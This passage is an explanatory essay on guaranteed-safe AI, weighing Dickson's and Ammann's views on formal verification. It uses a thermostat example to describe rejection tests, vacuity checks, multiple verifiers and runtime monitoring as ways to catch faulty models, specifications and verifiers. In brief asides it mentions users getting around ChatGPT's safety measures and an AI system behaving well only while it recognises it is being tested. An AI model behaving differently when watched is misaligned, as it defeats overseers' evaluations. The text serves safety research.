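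Dickson's main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. They had no proof about the physical landing, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the software from running. Dickson also argues that a strong guarantee would need a detailed measurement of the world's starting state, which nobody can obtain for the most serious AI threats. He accepts using formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, but disputes the claim that they can prove a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world.

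Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything the real system might do and possibly more. Without knowing exactly how much the heater adds, the engineers could write a model in which each heating step adds anything from 3 to 6 degrees, and require the policy to be safe for every value in that range. The 95-degree thermostat then fails, because it may heat the tank from 94 to 100. The 90-degree candidate passes, because it can't heat the tank above 95.

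The same reasoning weakens the argument about starting states, because a model can also allow for a range of starting states. It also suggests an answer to one of Dickson's harder cases, a machine that makes DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann proposes a simpler check of whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus won't infect anyone. Because the model is cautious, this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

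Ammann limits the claim to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots. The reply also relies on monitoring after deployment, so that the system switches to a more cautious policy if the world stops matching the model.

Ammann is right that if the model includes everything the tank can do, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the tank. But this doesn't show that anyone can build such a model, which Dickson doubts. An engineer who allowed for 3 to 5 degrees per step would also think the model was cautious, yet the 95-degree thermostat would still pass, with a predicted peak of 99 degrees.

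Rejection tests can show that a model is not a sound overapproximation. For the DNA machine, testers could check the model against viruses already known to infect people. If the model cleared any of them, it would be missing a way that viruses enter human cells. If it flagged them all, that would be some evidence that the model is sound, but it could still be wrong about a virus that uses a new route.

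The test therefore gives Dickson's side specific errors to cite, and Ammann's side a way to find and fix some of them before deployment. Running the verifier on a known-safe policy would also show whether the engineers had been too cautious. If they allowed for anything from 0 to 20 degrees of heating per step, the verifier would reject even the 85-degree thermostat, because under that assumption it could heat the tank from 84 to 104 degrees.

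Neither side can use the test to settle the dispute, because its outside labels come from harms people already know about. The most serious AI threats in Dickson's essay have little or no record of past accidents. For those threats, a rejection test has to rely on harms the testers can imagine and build, so a pass is weaker evidence.

### Two objections to the test

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI may feel that the rejection test brings back a weakness they wanted to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary safety testing because testers can miss failures. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A rejection test uses a finite sample, so it can also miss failures.

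Ordinary testing samples the candidate's behaviour, so any behaviour that nobody tried remains unexamined. A rejection test instead looks for the verifier's errors on a sample of policies known to be unsafe. The candidate's approval still rests on a proof that covers every possible run in W, and the test results are evidence about whether to believe that proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. This is less of a concern for a conventional verifier, a fixed program that treats test policies and candidates alike as long as it receives them in the same way. The concern would apply again if the verifier were itself a capable AI system.

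This reply seems mostly right, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. Even 300 independent rejections with no false approvals only support an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the false approval rate, and that bound doesn't apply to a policy designed to exploit an unknown bug. Dalrymple and colleagues still accept a safety case based on empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both.

One could also object that a verifier doesn't need testing if an independent program can check its proofs. Checking a proof may be simple even when finding it takes complicated software. For the 95-degree thermostat, the verifier could submit the range from 80 to 97 degrees as a safety certificate of the kind described earlier, and the checker would only have to test those 18 temperatures. If a bug made the verifier submit a wrong range, the check would fail.

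If a simple and trustworthy program checks every proof, testers have much less need for the part of the rejection test that plants hidden violations to catch bugs in the proof engine. But the checker takes the model W and the specification S as given, so it will accept a valid proof that rests on a wrong model or an empty specification. The proof for the 95-degree thermostat is valid, for example, yet the real tank still reaches 100 degrees. Testers still need policies that an outside source has labeled unsafe to find faults in the model or the specification.

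Dickson also objects that the checker can't verify that the machine in use is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which would tie a proof to a particular system and show if anyone had changed it. This would catch a mix-up between this week's controller and last week's, but it wouldn't be enough for the digit-reading networks, because the same file can work on one machine and fail on another.

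### What each check can detect

The table compares rejection tests with four other checks. Runtime monitoring here means comparing the model's predictions with sensor measurements.

| Check | Harm missing from the model | Harm allowed by the specification | Bug in the verifier | Wrong policy checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection test | Yes, with labels from outside the model | Yes, if the labels reflect the intended rule | Yes, if a test policy triggers the bug | Yes, if test policies go through the same loading step |
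| Vacuity check | Only if it leaves part of the specification with no effect | Only if part of the specification has no effect | No | No |
| Proof checking | No | No | Yes, if the bug leads to an invalid proof | Only if something ties the proof to the running policy |
| Several verifiers | No | No | Yes, unless they all make the same mistake | Only if they load the policy separately |
| Runtime monitoring | Yes, if the sensors show it in time | No | Only if the monitor also checks the specification | Only if the monitor also predicts the policy's actions |

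**Vacuity checking** is the check most similar to the rejection test. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman describe two ways to examine a specification after a system has satisfied it. Testers can change the specification, as in the vacuity check described earlier, or they can change the system. If the changed system still satisfies the specification, the specification doesn't cover the part they changed. A rejection test uses the second method, changing the system in ways that cause harm.

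Changing the specification usually takes less work because it doesn't require labelled policies. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, describes a simple version in which the tool adds the impossible requirement "assert false" to the end of each rule. Any rule that still passes had nothing to check. Certora calls this check useful but not a good measure of coverage, and refers readers to mutation testing for measuring coverage.

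Testers can find some vacuous specifications before they have a model or a policy. In *A framework for inherent vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2009) call a specification inherently vacuous if it can be mutated into a simpler one with the same meaning. They prove that these are exactly the specifications that are vacuous in every system that satisfies them. Testers can therefore mutate the specification and look for a simpler equivalent instead of examining every possible system.

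*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives an extreme example from a survey of people who knew this kind of logic. The requirement was that a vehicle's speed go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay over 100 for 20 seconds. One person's formula instead meant "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds".

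Every vehicle satisfies this formula, including a parked car, because its speed is never over 100. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the formula holds at that moment. Otherwise the speed is over 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the formula holds at the start. A rejection test that included a parked car would also expose the mistake.

An inherently vacuous specification may still be useful. Suppose S requires the tank to stay below 100 degrees, and also to stay below 100 whenever the heater is on. The second requirement adds nothing, so S is inherently vacuous, but S still rules out the policy "always heat". The rule about the missing alarm isn't inherently vacuous, because it would matter in a tank with an alarm. Testers therefore need to check it against the model to discover that it has no effect in this tank.

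Ball and Kupferman also apply vacuity to test suites. If a suite would still pass with a stricter specification, the suite needs more tests or part of the specification can never matter in that system. Testers can adapt this idea to the rejection suite by deleting one clause of S at a time and rerunning the suite. If deleting "never falls below 60" changes no verdicts, the suite probably lacks a policy that lets the tank get too cold.

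**Using several verifiers.** A disagreement between verifiers is a good reason to look for a bug, but verifiers can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the experiments by Szász and colleagues, comparing verdicts would have exposed a disagreement on the middle order-based network, which four configurations detected and six missed, but not on the hardest one, which all ten missed. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections to luck, because the methods behind them don't guarantee the right answer. Adding verifiers also won't reveal a wrong heater value, because they all use the same W.

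**Runtime monitoring.** A monitor can catch the wrong heater value quickly. After one heating step from 80 degrees, W predicts 83 but the thermometer reads 86. If the monitor then turns the heater off, it prevents the 95-degree thermostat from overheating the tank at step 6. The fallback needs checking too. With the heater off, the tank cools from 86 to 58 degrees in 14 steps, so if S also forbids temperatures below 60, somebody has to take over before then.

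Ammann also describes a verifier that checks only whether a simple backup controller could still rescue the system after the next few steps. This is easier than proving that a complex policy is safe indefinitely, but it still relies on the model. In W, heating the tank once from 96 degrees brings it to 99, and the backup can then turn the heater off, but in the real tank the same step brings it to 102.

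The monitor also depends on its sensors. In the earlier example, the thermometer reads no higher than 95, and the engineers had copied that limit into W. Under "always heat", with a heater that adds 3 degrees, the prediction and the reading agree at every step, even when the water reaches 101. A separate sensor, such as a pressure gauge or a second thermometer with a wider range, could reveal that the water is hotter than the first thermometer shows.

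A monitor that only compares predictions with readings won't detect a bad specification either. If W is accurate and S limits the thermostat setting instead of the temperature, the readings under "always heat" will match the predictions all the way to 101.

Engineers can make the same comparison before deployment by checking whether W could have produced the recorded runs of the real system. Even safe runs can reveal an error in W. For example, if the real heater raises the temperature from 80 to 86 degrees in one step, a model in which it adds only 3 degrees per step is wrong.
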